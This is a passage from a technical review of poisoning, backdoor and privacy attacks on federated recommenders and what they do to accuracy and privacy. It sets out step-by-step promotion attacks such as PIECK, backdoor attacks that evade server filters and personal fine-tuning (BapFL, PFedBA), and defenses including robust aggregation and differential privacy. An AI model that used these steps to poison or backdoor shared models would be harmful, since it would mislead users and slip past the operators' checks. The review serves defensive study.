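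This attack worked with 1% of all interactions but failed completely with none. On MovieLens-100K, its hit ratio rose from 0.1% with 1% of users hostile to 0.8% with 2% and 74% with 3%. A test at a single low percentage of hostile users could therefore make a system look safe when a slightly higher percentage would break it.

PIECK needs neither public interactions nor popularity figures. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, noticed that popular items' embeddings change more from round to round, and for longer, because more phones train on them. The attack works as follows:

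1. Save the item embeddings each time the server picks a fake account.
2. Add up how far each item's embedding has moved between these snapshots, and take the ten or so that moved most as the popular items.
3. Either move the target's embedding toward those of the popular items, or treat the popular items' embeddings as if they belonged to users and raise the target's score for them.

The second option in step 3 works because training pulls a popular item's embedding toward the embeddings of the many people who chose it. In the bookshop, *Atlas* has the embedding (0.9, 0.2), close to Ana's (1.0, 0.2), so an update that would work on a customer with the same embedding as *Atlas* also works on Ana. This option was stronger than the first on matrix factorization. The first option became less effective late in training, probably because by then the model no longer recommended even popular items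 to everyone.

*Spattack*, from July 2025, aims at a chosen group of users, such as older people. The attacker picks items that should identify the group, such as medicines and canes, and defines the group as everyone who has all of them. Using fake accounts, the attacker invents embeddings for users inside and outside the group and pushes the two sets apart. The attacker then raises the target item's score for the first set and lowers it for the second, adjusting the balance between these two goals as training goes on.

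The table shows results on MovieLens-1M. Accuracy is again measured by held-out films in the top ten. It is comparable only within a row, because the recommenders differ between rows and the tests probably do too.

| Attack | Extra knowledge | Recommender | Hostile share of users | Hit ratio | Accuracy without → with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | Popular items | Neural | 10% | 100% (top 5) | Reported as competitive |
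| FedRecAttack | 1% of interactions | Matrix factorization | 10% | 97.4% (top 10) | 59.4% → 59.0% |
| PIECK, second version | None | Matrix factorization | 5% | 98.0% (top 10) | 61.3% → 61.0% |
| Spattack | Items that identify the group | Neural | 0.1% | 100% in the group, 12.3% outside (top 10) | 7.8% → 7.8% |

An operator who watches only overall accuracy would miss the last three attacks. Rong and colleagues argue that PipAttack is easier to notice, since accuracy was 43.8% under it and 59.4% without an attack. But accuracy was also about 44% under three other attacks in that test, which promoted nothing at the same budget, so the gap probably comes from a different recommender rather than from PipAttack. When Zhang, Li and colleagues ran PipAttack without its popularity data against a neural recommender, accuracy fell only from 47.7% to 46.5%.

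Spattack needed few hostile accounts, but its targeting was less precise than the percentages suggest. On MovieLens-100K, where it had at most two such accounts, the published figures fit a target group of seven people. All seven saw the item in their top ten, but so did 359 of the 935 people outside the group, and 59 outsiders saw it in their top five. Spattack still reached hundreds of people with at most two accounts, while the fake ratings in IndirectAD needed about one account per person reached. The recommender in the Spattack test was neural, so the attacker could also alter the shared layers that score every item for everyone.

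In the same tests, PipAttack put the item it promoted in every user's top five on MovieLens-1M with 0.1% of users hostile, a hundredth of the share used in the PipAttack paper's own test. The share of hostile users an attack needs therefore depends on details of the setup.

### Four standard defenses on a few numbers

Servers can replace plain averaging with a rule that limits the effect of extreme updates:

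- **Clipping** shrinks any update above a set size down to that size.
- **The median** takes the middle value for each number in the model.
- **The trimmed mean** drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.
- **Krum** keeps only the update most similar to the others. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several similar ones.

The table applies these rules to one number in a book's embedding. The clipping limit is 0.5, and the trimmed mean drops one value at each end.

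| | *Atlas*, one hostile phone | *Atlas*, all phones honest | *Fishing*, two hostile phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest changes | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Hostile changes | 5.0 | None | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Average of honest changes | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| Plain average of all | 1.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Clipping | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
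| Krum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In the first column, every rule removes most of the damage.

In the second column, the −0.6 comes from a genuine customer, not an attacker. This customer bought *Atlas* but otherwise has unusual tastes. Their embedding has a negative first number, so the purchase moves the book's embedding in the opposite direction from everyone else's. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all discard this change, so the book's embedding suits typical buyers better and this customer worse. Clipping keeps most of the change. Rong and colleagues point out that such differences are normal in recommenders, because people's embeddings vary widely, and that privacy noise makes honest updates even harder to tell from hostile ones.

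In the third column, the hostile phones are the majority for that book, so the median, the trimmed mean and Krum discard the one honest change and keep the hostile value. This is worse than a plain average. Clipping does nothing because both hostile changes are within the limit.

### When few honest phones update an item

Attackers can easily become the majority for a rare item, even when they are a small minority of all users. Let p be the hostile share of participants and h the chance that an honest participant's phone trains on the item. If every hostile phone sends an update for it, Zhang, Li and colleagues calculate that

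hostile share of the item's updates = p / (p + (1 − p) × h)

If 5% of phones are hostile and all of them send updates for the same item, they send 10% of that item's updates when half of honest phones train on it, but 84% when only 1% do. Hostile updates are the majority whenever fewer than 5.3% of honest phones train on the item.

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the standard defenses don't work against PIECK, but their results are more mixed. The table shows results for the second version of the attack on MovieLens-100K when 5% of users are malicious.

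| Defense | Matrix factorization: hit ratio | Accuracy | Neural: hit ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 57.7% | 100% | 45.4% |
| Clipping | 0.1% | 55.3% | 100% | 45.2% |
| Median | 0% | 54.9% | 100% | 44.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 48.5% | 55.9% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Krum | 0% | 51.3% | 100% | 44.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 59.2% | 55.7% | 100% | 45.4% |
| PIECK paper's defense | 0% | 55.9% | 0% | 43.7% |

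Clipping, the median and Krum all stopped the attack on matrix factorization, but they lowered accuracy by two to six percentage points. The median seems to have worked because hostile updates fell just short of a majority. The average user in this dataset has rated 106 of the 1,682 films, and each phone also trains on an equal number of random films its owner hasn't rated. An honest phone therefore has about a 7% chance of training on any given unrated film, so by the formula about 44% of the updates are hostile. The trimmed mean cut only 5% from each end, so most of the hostile updates survived.

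A sparser catalog would be much harder to protect. In the same study's Amazon music data, the average person has about 10 of 11,797 items. For an item nobody owns, over 98% of the updates would be hostile, so the median should fail. Zhang, Li and colleagues report similar trends on their other datasets but omit the figures.

*Spattack* fits this explanation. The median weakened that attack when very few users were hostile, especially on the denser film data, but stopped working once at least 1% were. The median also noticeably reduced accuracy. On the neural recommender in the table, none of the standard rules affected PIECK. Its designers attribute this to the learned scoring function, which they consider easier to poison than a dot product.

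The same weakness lets an attacker ruin recommendations in general. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different attack also named Spattack. In its strongest form, the attacker knows every honest update and sends the opposite of their total, so the model stops learning. A weaker attacker can have all the fake accounts send the same random noise. With 3% of users hostile and no defense, accuracy fell by 47% to 98% of its original value, depending on the dataset, the measure and the version of the attack. On the Steam dataset, the noise version cut the share of users whose held-out game ranked in the top ten from 69% to 3%.

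In that dataset, 97% of games have fewer than 200 interactions. If 5% of users are hostile, the attacker can send up to 197 updates for every game. An account that updates the whole catalog would look odd, but the attack still worked when each account changed no more items than the busiest genuine user. In some tests, the median gave worse results than averaging, as in the *Fishing* example.

Newer attacks also adapt to the server's rule. Mi and colleagues describe HidAttack, which learns the most effective hostile updates during training, and UA-FedRec, which uses fake interaction counts to give its updates more weight. A server that weights each phone by its reported amount of data should therefore cap that weight.

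### A defense that runs on users' phones

The defense proposed with PIECK changes how genuine phones train, instead of filtering what they send. Each phone finds the popular items by the same method as the attacker, then minimizes

L − β × S − γ × D

L is the ordinary training loss. S is the average similarity between the embeddings of popular items and those of the other items the phone trains on. D measures how much the user's embedding differs from those of the popular items. Because the phone subtracts both terms, training increases them. Increasing S makes popular items harder to tell from others, which spoils the first version of the attack. Increasing D makes them poor substitutes for users, which spoils the second. The weights β and γ control how much accuracy the phone gives up for this.

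Both terms are necessary. The first version of the attack had a hit ratio on matrix factorization of 87% with no defense, 26% with S alone, 49% with D alone and 1.3% with both. The defense added about half a second per training round for matrix factorization and 1.1 seconds for the neural recommender.

This defense was the only one in the table that protected the neural recommender, and it reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. But it is designed for attacks that rely on popular items or estimated users, and the tests did not include an attacker who knew about it and adapted. For instance, if popularity figures are public, an attacker doesn't have to infer popularity from embeddings. The defense also depends on genuine users' phones running the modified software, so the operator should test it with some phones on an old version.

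### Do personal models keep backdoors out?

The promotion attacks affect everyone or a whole group, but a backdoor takes effect only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. Partial sharing might protect people from backdoors, since each person's model has a part that no attacker can change.

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, tested the idea in 600 image classification experiments. They used handwritten characters split among 200 clients and small photographs split among 100. One hostile client took part in every tenth round. For three of the four kinds of trigger, it marked half its training images with a pattern and gave them a false label. It could change its data but not its training software.

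Methods with full sharing, in which each client adapts a copy of the whole model, gave little protection. In one test, even 50 further passes over a client's own clean data did not change the attack's success rate. FedRep shares the layers that turn an image into features but keeps the final layer, which turns features into a label, on each device. It protected clients much better, keeping the success rate below 20% for the strongest trigger and below 10% for the others.

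The backdoor had still entered the shared layers of FedRep. When Qin and colleagues plotted the features, most images with the trigger formed their own cluster, but an honest client's final layer had never learned to connect that cluster with the attacker's label. FedBN, which keeps a different set of layers private, also resisted the attacks on the photographs. It lost this protection on the larger network when all clients had similar data, because private layers block a backdoor only if they differ between clients.

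Qin and colleagues used this to design a defense called Simple-Tuning. After training, each client resets its final layer to random values and retrains only that layer on its own data. With a shared model, Simple-Tuning cut the strongest trigger's success rate from 97.5% to 47.2% on a large network and from 76.7% to 13.8% on a small one, and slightly raised accuracy. Retraining the final layer without first resetting it had almost no effect.

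The protection was much weaker against an attacker who controls the training software as well as the data. In *BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the hostile client trains its final layer only on clean images, so that the layer resembles an honest client's. It then holds that layer fixed and trains the shared layers to give images with the trigger the same features as genuine images of the target class. During this second step, it adds random noise to its final layer to imitate the variety of other people's final layers. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on handwritten digits, 81% on pictures of clothing and 59% on photographs. Of six defenses, including Simple-Tuning, only Multi-Krum was effective, and an attack modified to evade it succeeded 71% of the time.

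*Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) also lets the attacker design the trigger. Its attack, PFedBA, searches for a trigger that changes the model in nearly the same direction as training on its normal task. The poisoned model then stays close to a clean one, so neither the server's filters nor later personal training removes the backdoor. The attack worked against ten personalization methods, eight with full sharing and two with partial sharing, and against six defenses.

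Unlike Qin and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues found that older attacks failed to put a backdoor into personal models on the clothing pictures, even with full sharing. The two studies used different attacks and data, so neither result supports a general rule about how much sharing is safe.

All of this evidence comes from image classification, except for a PFedBA test on network traffic from household devices. Attacks on recommenders give a reason not to assume that the protection carries over to other systems. FedRecAttack and PIECK both succeeded even though every user's embedding stayed private, because the private embedding responds to shared item embeddings, which the attacker can adjust until it responds as intended. An operator of a language-model assistant with shared adapter parts would have to test the protection directly. The operator would train with a simulated hostile participant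 who controls the software, then send requests with and without the trigger from other people's accounts, with the private components of those accounts switched on.

### Hiding updates or inspecting them

Secure aggregation protects honest users by giving the server only the sum of their updates, but defenses against poisoning such as the median and Krum need the individual updates. In the *Fishing* example, the server would receive only a total of 0.6, which three honest phones could also have produced. If a hostile phone sent a change of 500, the server could not identify which phone sent it. An operator can combine both kinds of protection in several ways, each with drawbacks.

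**Proofs about hidden updates.** Each phone can attach a cryptographic proof that its update is below a size limit, without revealing the update. This lets clipping, which requires checking each update separately, work with secure aggregation. The phones have to do more computation and send more data. The proof shows only that the update is small, so the two hostile changes to *Fishing* would pass. Clipping did stop PIECK on matrix factorization, so this option has some value there, but clipping had no effect on the neural recommender.

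**Small groups.** The server can apply secure aggregation within groups of phones and compare the group totals using a median or a similar rule. If 5% of participants are hostile and the server forms groups at random, 40% of groups of ten contain at least one hostile phone. With 14 or more phones per group, most groups contain one, and the median of the totals is no longer safe. But smaller groups hide each person's contribution less well. In the earlier example of a shop with 10,000 books, the chance that nobody else had trained on a given book of Ben's was 61% with 100 phones. It rises to 96% in a group of ten, so the group's total for that book would usually be Ben's own change.

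Several servers run by different organizations can jointly calculate a median without any of them seeing an individual update. A protected area of a processor can also calculate it privately. Comparing encrypted numbers takes far more computation than adding them, and users have to trust that the servers won't collude or that the hardware is secure. Both methods also keep the median's weaknesses. If attackers' phones send most of the updates for a rare book, the attackers can still control the result.

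**Checks that don't need individual updates.** The phone-side defense from the PIECK paper and Simple-Tuning both work under secure aggregation, since genuine users run them on their own devices. The server can also test the combined model on volunteers' profiles after each round. It should track how often each item is recommended to them, because the promotion attacks barely changed overall accuracy. If an obscure item suddenly appears in many lists, the server can restore the previous model. This check can't identify the accounts responsible, and it may also hold back a book that has become popular for genuine reasons.

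## Bounding each user's influence with differential privacy

Many of the defenses described so far stop known attacks but fail against an attacker who adapts. Differential privacy limits how much one user's data can change what a system produces, whatever the attacker knows or tries. It does this by adding random noise, which usually makes the system's recommendations less accurate.

### The definition

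Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. For example, D might include Ben's history and D′ might leave it out. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's noise, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every other customer's history. The parameter ε limits the factor by which Ben's data can change a probability. δ allows a small extra change, and researchers usually keep δ below 1 divided by the number of users. If δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

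| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Most that a probability of 1% can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.996% |

(The last two figures stay below 100% because the inequality also limits how unlikely the opposite outcome can become.)

The last column also limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly classifies Ben as a member 1% of the time when the system hasn't used his data, the column gives the highest rate at which it can correctly classify him as a member when the system has. At ε = 10, the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

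Suppose the shop wants to publish how many customers bought both *Atlas* and *Diabetes*. The answer is 1 with Ben and 0 without him. For pure differential privacy, the shop can add noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 the noise is typically about 10, so readers can learn little about Ben from the published number. The same noise would barely change the count for a pair of books with 5,000 buyers in common.

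### One rating or a whole history

A differential privacy guarantee is hard to interpret unless the operator specifies what counts as one person's data. Some systems protect a single rating, and others protect everything a user has contributed. Privacy loss adds up across ratings, so if a system protects each rating with ε = 1, the guarantee for someone with 80 ratings weakens to ε = 80.

*Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited* (Jain, Thakkar and Thakurta, 2018) converts its privacy guarantees for a person's whole history into guarantees for a single rating. Its experiments used at most 80 ratings per person on most datasets, so ε = 0.1 to 5 for a whole history corresponds to ε = 0.00125 to 0.0625 for one rating.

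Protecting each rating separately would make it hard to tell whether Ben bought *Diabetes*, but if he also bought a low-sugar cookbook and a guide to insulin, an attacker could combine the weak evidence from all three. *Private Alternating Least Squares* (Chien, Jain et al., 2021) protects each user's whole history because one person's ratings tend to be related and can identify that person.

Even protecting whole accounts may not be enough when two accounts contain the same information. *Fast Differentially Private Matrix Factorization* (Liu, Wang and Smola, 2015) describes a couple who both use a service that recommends places to visit. Their histories are so similar that each may get recommendations for places only the other has been to. If both accounts record the same visit, the guarantee for that visit weakens from ε to 2ε.

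### Why personalization needs joint differential privacy

The ordinary definition of differential privacy would rule out useful personalization if it were applied to all of a shop's recommendations at once. Ben's own list is part of that output, so he would have to get nearly the same recommendations whether he had bought cookbooks or fishing guides.

Joint differential privacy leaves a person's own results out of the comparison. For every user i,

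Pr[A₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where D and D′ differ only in user i's data, and A₋ᵢ is everything the algorithm gives to everyone except user i. Ben's list can depend on his history as much as the shop likes, but everyone else's lists, taken together, can depend on it only slightly. The guarantee therefore holds even if all the other customers work together against him, which covers the nearest-neighbor attack with any number of fake accounts. It doesn't cover a list that Ben posts online or shares with his family.

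It also doesn't protect Ben from the operator, who may hold all the raw data. Local differential privacy does, because each phone randomizes its owner's history before sending it, but it requires much more noise. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) gives formulas for one such method. At ε = 1, a phone reports each film its owner liked with 73% probability and each other film with 27% probability. The paper's MovieLens data has 3,258 films and an average of 138 ratings per person, so a typical report would contain about 101 real choices and 839 false ones. Even with this much noise, the ε of 1 would protect only one film at a time.

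### From the Netflix Prize to private matrix factorization

*Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (Mironov and McSherry, 2009) introduced the main idea behind private recommenders. It split each algorithm into a learning phase, which adds noise to patterns drawn from everyone's data, and a recommendation phase, which applies those patterns to one person's own history. The paper adapted leading algorithms from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, and the adapted versions still beat Cinematch, Netflix's own system.

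Later work tried to combine this split with a firmer guarantee and better accuracy. Liu and colleagues drew the embeddings at random from a probability distribution that makes better-fitting embeddings more likely. In theory this provides privacy without other noise, but the full guarantee holds only if the sampling runs long enough to match that distribution. Jain and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because they couldn't establish its actual ε and δ.

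*Differentially Private Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (Wang and Tang, 2017) applies two approaches to item-to-item filtering. One adds noise during training and protects single ratings, while the other uses sampling and protects whole histories. Both were more accurate than private matrix factorization when ε was fairly small, but less accurate when ε was large.

Jain and colleagues were the first to prove that a recommender could protect each user's whole history and still make accurate predictions, given enough users. Their proof requires the number of users to grow faster than the number of items raised to the power of 1.25. They tested their method with up to 995,000 users, but mostly on catalogs of 100 to 400 items.

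Chien and colleagues improved on this with a private version of alternating least squares, a standard way to train matrix factorization. The ordinary version fixes the item embeddings and calculates the best embedding for each user, then fixes the user embeddings and calculates the best one for each item, and repeats. The private version works like this:

1. Keep at most k ratings from each person and limit the size of each rating.
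2. Calculate each person's embedding from their own ratings and the current item embeddings, without noise. Shorten it if it exceeds a maximum length.
3. For each item, add up two quantities over the people who rated it, and add noise to both sums.
4. Calculate the new item embedding from the two noisy sums, then return to step 2.

If an embedding is a single number, the sums in step 3 are

H = λ + Σ u² and w = Σ r × u

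where u is a person's embedding, r is that person's rating of the item, and λ is the penalty on large values. The item's new embedding is w/H. (With longer embeddings, H becomes a matrix, and the algorithm multiplies w by its inverse.)

Suppose a larger bookshop has 1,000 buyers of *Atlas*, but Ben is still the only buyer of *Diabetes*. Every buyer's embedding is 1, every purchase counts as a rating of 1, and λ is 1. The noise happens to add 12 to H and subtract 9 from w.

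| | *Atlas* | *Diabetes* | *Diabetes* without Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1,001 | 2 | 1 |
| w | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Embedding without noise | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Embedding with noise | 0.978 | −0.57 | −0.69 |

The noise barely changes the embedding of *Atlas*, but the embedding of *Diabetes* is now almost entirely noise. An attacker who sees −0.57 can't tell whether Ben bought the book, but the shop also can't learn who else might like it.

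Only the item embeddings combine data from several people. Each person's final embedding depends on those noisy item embeddings and that person's own ratings, so it needs no additional noise. Because the server needs only sums over users, the operator could also use secure aggregation to hide individual contributions from the server.

The basic algorithm needs noise with a standard deviation of

σ = √(2kT × (ε + ln(1/δ))) / ε

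multiplied by the most that one person can add to the sum. T is the number of rounds. Keeping four times as many ratings per person therefore doubles the noise, as does running four times as many rounds. Alternating least squares suits private training because it needs few rounds. The private models worked best with one to three, while the ordinary ones ran for 15.

### How much accuracy the noise costs

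Chien and colleagues tested their method on two sets of film ratings. MovieLens 10M has 69,878 users and 10,677 films, and the task was to predict ratings. MovieLens 20M, as they used it, has 136,677 users and 20,108 films, and the task was to recommend films that a person had chosen. The table gives the root-mean-square error in stars, which counts large mistakes more heavily, for MovieLens 10M and the recall for the top 20 recommendations for MovieLens 20M. δ was 0.00001 for MovieLens 10M and 1/136,677 for MovieLens 20M.

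| Test | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 10M, error | 0.940 | 0.873 | 0.853 | 0.837 | 0.785 |
| MovieLens 20M, recall | 31.2% | 33.3% | 33.7% | 34.4% | 36.0% |

(The 36.0% is an earlier published result for ordinary alternating least squares.)

At ε = 1, error was 20% higher and recall 13% lower than without privacy. The results were better at ε = 10, but that setting guarantees almost no privacy. On the 400 most-rated films, the new method's error was 7% to 11.6% lower than that of Jain and colleagues' method. The 2009 method did worse on those films than always predicting the average rating.

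Part of the loss in accuracy comes from discarding ratings rather than from adding noise. On MovieLens 10M, limiting each person to 50 ratings raised a non-private model's error from 0.785 to 0.812, about 40% of the total increase at ε = 10. Keeping each person's ratings of the least popular films, instead of a random selection, lowered the private model's error from 0.870 to 0.854 because it gave those films more data.

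These averages don't show that the private models learned embeddings only for the more popular films, since the embeddings of the others would have been mostly noise. At ε = 1 on MovieLens 10M, the models learned embeddings for 5% of the films, which accounted for more than half of the ratings. For any other film, the system predicted the person's own average rating. On MovieLens 20M, the best models used only 5% to 10% of the films at every value of ε, so a system can keep most of its recall while learning nothing about most items.

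The reported ε also leaves out the privacy loss from choosing the settings. Chien and colleagues tried many combinations of settings on the real data and kept the best, and that choice can reveal something about the data. They point to methods that account for this, but an operator who copies the reported ε without using one of them would overstate the protection.

More users would reduce the error from noise. In the paper's theoretical analysis, this error depends mainly on ε multiplied by the number of users, if the catalog and the share of items each person rates stay the same. A service with ten times as many users could therefore use an ε about a tenth as large for the same error.

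### What the guarantee means for fake accounts

Differential privacy limits poisoning as well as leakage, because a fake account is one user too. Start with the genuine data and add the fake accounts one at a time. With pure joint differential privacy, each addition multiplies the probability of any outcome for the genuine users by at most e^ε, so k accounts can multiply it by at most

e^(kε)

Suppose *Fishing* would have a 1% chance of appearing on Ana's list without an attack. At ε = 0.1, ten fake accounts can raise this to at most 2.7%. The same limit applies to the expected hit ratio, since that is an average of such probabilities. At ε = 1, the limit is 20% for three accounts and a useless 99.996% for ten.

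Chien and colleagues' guarantee also has a δ, which adds a term that grows with the number of accounts:

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For ten accounts, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this adds only 0.016 percentage points.

The bound holds no matter how the attacker fills in the fake profiles. It also limits the promotion of a single item, unlike the certificate from voting among many recommenders. But it requires a very small ε. Limiting the effect of 1,000 fake accounts to a factor of 2.7 requires an ε of 0.001, while the smallest ε in Chien and colleagues' MovieLens tests was 0.8.

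A larger service could use a smaller ε and still be accurate enough, but it would probably face more fake accounts too. If 70,000 users are enough for acceptable accuracy at ε = 1, the theory suggests that 70 million would be enough at ε = 0.001. The bound would then limit the influence of 1,000 fake accounts on the larger service as tightly as it limits that of one on the smaller. In both cases, the number of fake accounts is about 0.0014% of the number of genuine users, far below the poisoning ratios in the published attacks.

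A private system may resist attacks better than this worst-case bound suggests. Liu and colleagues point out that limiting or down-weighting the ratings of very active users also limits what a malicious user can do. Training only on popular items would stop a few fake accounts from giving an obscure book a useful embedding, unless there were enough accounts to make the book count as popular. The formula doesn't capture such effects, so an operator should measure them by running the attacks on the private system.

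### Who loses accuracy

The bound applies equally to genuine customers. If ten fake accounts can barely change how often the shop recommends *Fishing*, then ten real people who loved it can barely change that either. The bound therefore worsens recommendations mainly for items with few buyers and for the people who like them.

Parsarad and Wagner measured this with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a general method for training models privately. It calculates how each training example would change the model, shrinks any change above a set size, averages the changes and adds noise. They tested four recommenders on film ratings and on Yelp reviews of businesses in Arizona.

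At ε of about 1, neural collaborative filtering lost less than 10% of its ranking quality. The two matrix-factorization methods lost more, especially for niche users. The paper defines a niche user as someone with fewer than half of their items among the most popular fifth. A variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs a person's history, was the most sensitive to noise, and its quality fell sharply for groups with little data.

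In most of the models, a training example is one interaction or a comparison between two items, so the guarantee covers only a small part of a person's history. These results therefore don't show that protecting whole histories reduces accuracy by less than 10%. In the autoencoder, an example is normally a person's entire history, so its guarantee would cover much more, which may be one reason it lost more accuracy.

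One remedy is to recommend rare items based on their descriptions, without using other customers' purchases. This uses none of the privacy budget, but the shop loses whatever it could have learned from the few people who bought those items.

### When no algorithm can be both private and accurate

For some recommendations, the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. In *Personalized Social Recommendations*, Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2011) studied systems that use only the links in a social network, such as friendships. Their privacy guarantee protects a single link rather than a whole person. They measured accuracy as the average usefulness of the system's recommendations divided by the usefulness of the best possible one.

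Suppose a site suggests one new contact to Ana and prefers people who share many friends with her. The argument goes as follows:

1. An accurate system must usually suggest one of the few good candidates. Among the millions of others, there must be someone, say Dev, whom it almost never suggests.
2. Adding t links between Dev and Ana's friends would make him the best candidate.
3. An accurate system would then have to suggest him often.
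4. Each added link can multiply his probability by at most e^ε, so t links can multiply it by at most e^(tε).

If a good candidate is Γ times as likely as Dev to be suggested before the change, then

ε ≥ ln(Γ) / t

This is the same calculation as for fake accounts, with links in place of accounts. With t = 150 and ε = 0.1, no algorithm can guarantee accuracy above 46% in a network of 400 million people with 100 good candidates. If Ana has only ten friends, about 11 links are enough to make Dev the best candidate, and the same formula limits the guaranteed accuracy to about 1%.

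Tests on real networks confirmed that the limit on accuracy is severe. In a sample of 96,403 Twitter accounts, with ε = 1, the proven limit is below 3% for 95% of users, whatever the algorithm. Even at ε = 3, it is below 30% for 79% of them. A network of Wikipedia editors did better because it had more links per person, but at ε = 1 at least 30% of its users would still get an accuracy below 40%. The least connected people lost the most, though they probably need suggestions the most.

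One of the algorithms they tested shows why. If one link can change a score by at most 1, the algorithm suggests each candidate with probability proportional to e^(ε × score). With ε = 1, someone who has five friends in common with Ana gets a weight of e⁵, or about 148, while a stranger gets 1. But 96,000 strangers have a combined weight of 96,000, so the system would suggest the good candidate only about 0.15% of the time.

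These limits are consistent with Chien and colleagues' results. Changing what a recommender has learned about a popular film would take many ratings, so t is large and the limit is weak. The proof matters most when a recommendation depends on a handful of people, as with contact suggestions, rare books and systems that rely on only a few similar users.

### Retraining and large values of ε

Each time the shop retrains on Ben's data and releases a new model, it reveals a little more about him. If it retrains every week with ε = 1, simply adding up the privacy losses gives ε = 52 after a year.

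With the kind of noise Chien and colleagues used, a more careful calculation gives a lower total. Their formula is

ε = ρ² + 2ρ × √ln(1/δ)

where ρ² measures the privacy loss and adds up over training runs. With δ = 0.00001, one run at ε = 1 has a ρ² of 0.021. Over 52 runs this comes to 1.08, which gives a total ε of 8.1. That is much better than 52 but still a weak guarantee. To keep the year's total at 1, the shop would need about seven times as much noise in every run.

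The shop can avoid some of this by retraining the item embeddings less often. When Ben buys a book, the shop can immediately recalculate his embedding from the item embeddings it has already released, without reducing his privacy any further. However, new books would not get embeddings until the next training run.

As long as the shop trains each model from scratch, the weekly ε still limits how much fake accounts can change any one week's lists, but the attacker gets 52 chances a year.

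Operators who use a large ε can argue that the guarantee assumes an attacker who knows everything except Ben's data, while real attackers know far less. Parsarad and Wagner cite an evaluation in which DP-SGD protected people better in practice than several newer defenses, even at high values of ε. But the evidence for safety then comes from the attacks people have tried, as with any other defense. In federated recommenders, the RAIFLE attack still inferred many interactions at a noise level its designers considered typical. An operator who publishes an ε should also publish δ, what counts as one unit of data, how many training runs the figure covers, and whether it includes the privacy loss from choosing the settings.

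### Language models

Operators who train language models on users' text face the same choice of unit. Google's VaultGemma protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, according to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). The paper's fine-tuning experiments protect individual documents, which is equivalent to protecting individual people only if each person wrote a single document. If Ben wrote 100 documents, the guarantee for him could be as weak as 100ε.

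This helps explain Kandpal and colleagues' result on the Enron emails, where an attacker could still identify some of the writers despite noise designed to protect single emails. To protect Ben as a person, the system has to combine all the changes his data would make in a training step and limit the total. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cites two methods, from 2024 and 2025, for protecting all of a user's text.

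Protecting even single examples still reduces model quality. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that private fine-tuning often produces substantially worse models than ordinary fine-tuning, and proposes training only selected layers to narrow the gap. Private training also needs very large batches, so that the noise is small compared with the combined effect of many examples, which is a problem for an operator with only a few hundred users.

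Systems with shared adapters or shared scoring functions could use the same split as private alternating least squares. The operator would add noise when training the shared parts, then fit each person's few private numbers to that person's own data without noise. LINEUP and LoRe already separate the shared parts from the private numbers, so they would be natural systems to test this on.

A system that regularly retrieves one user's text and repeats it to another, however, can't satisfy joint differential privacy with a small ε and δ. Suppose an assistant puts Ben's note about the Larkmoor clinic in Ana's prompt and repeats it to her. Without Ben's data, the chance of that answer would be practically zero, and multiplying it by e^ε still gives practically zero. To meet the definition, the system would have to share only noisy summaries drawn from many people.

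### Traits that follow from general patterns

Differential privacy doesn't stop inferences from general patterns, such as a guess that Ben has diabetes because most people who buy the same cookbooks have it. Parsarad and Wagner cite research showing that the items people choose can reveal their occupation and political orientation.

Differential privacy guarantees only that Ben loses nothing by taking part. He may still be harmed by the guess, for example if an insurer acts on it. Adding more noise wouldn't prevent this, because a pattern shared by thousands of people remains detectable. The shop would have to restrict what it predicts or shows, for instance by not linking cookbooks to medical titles.
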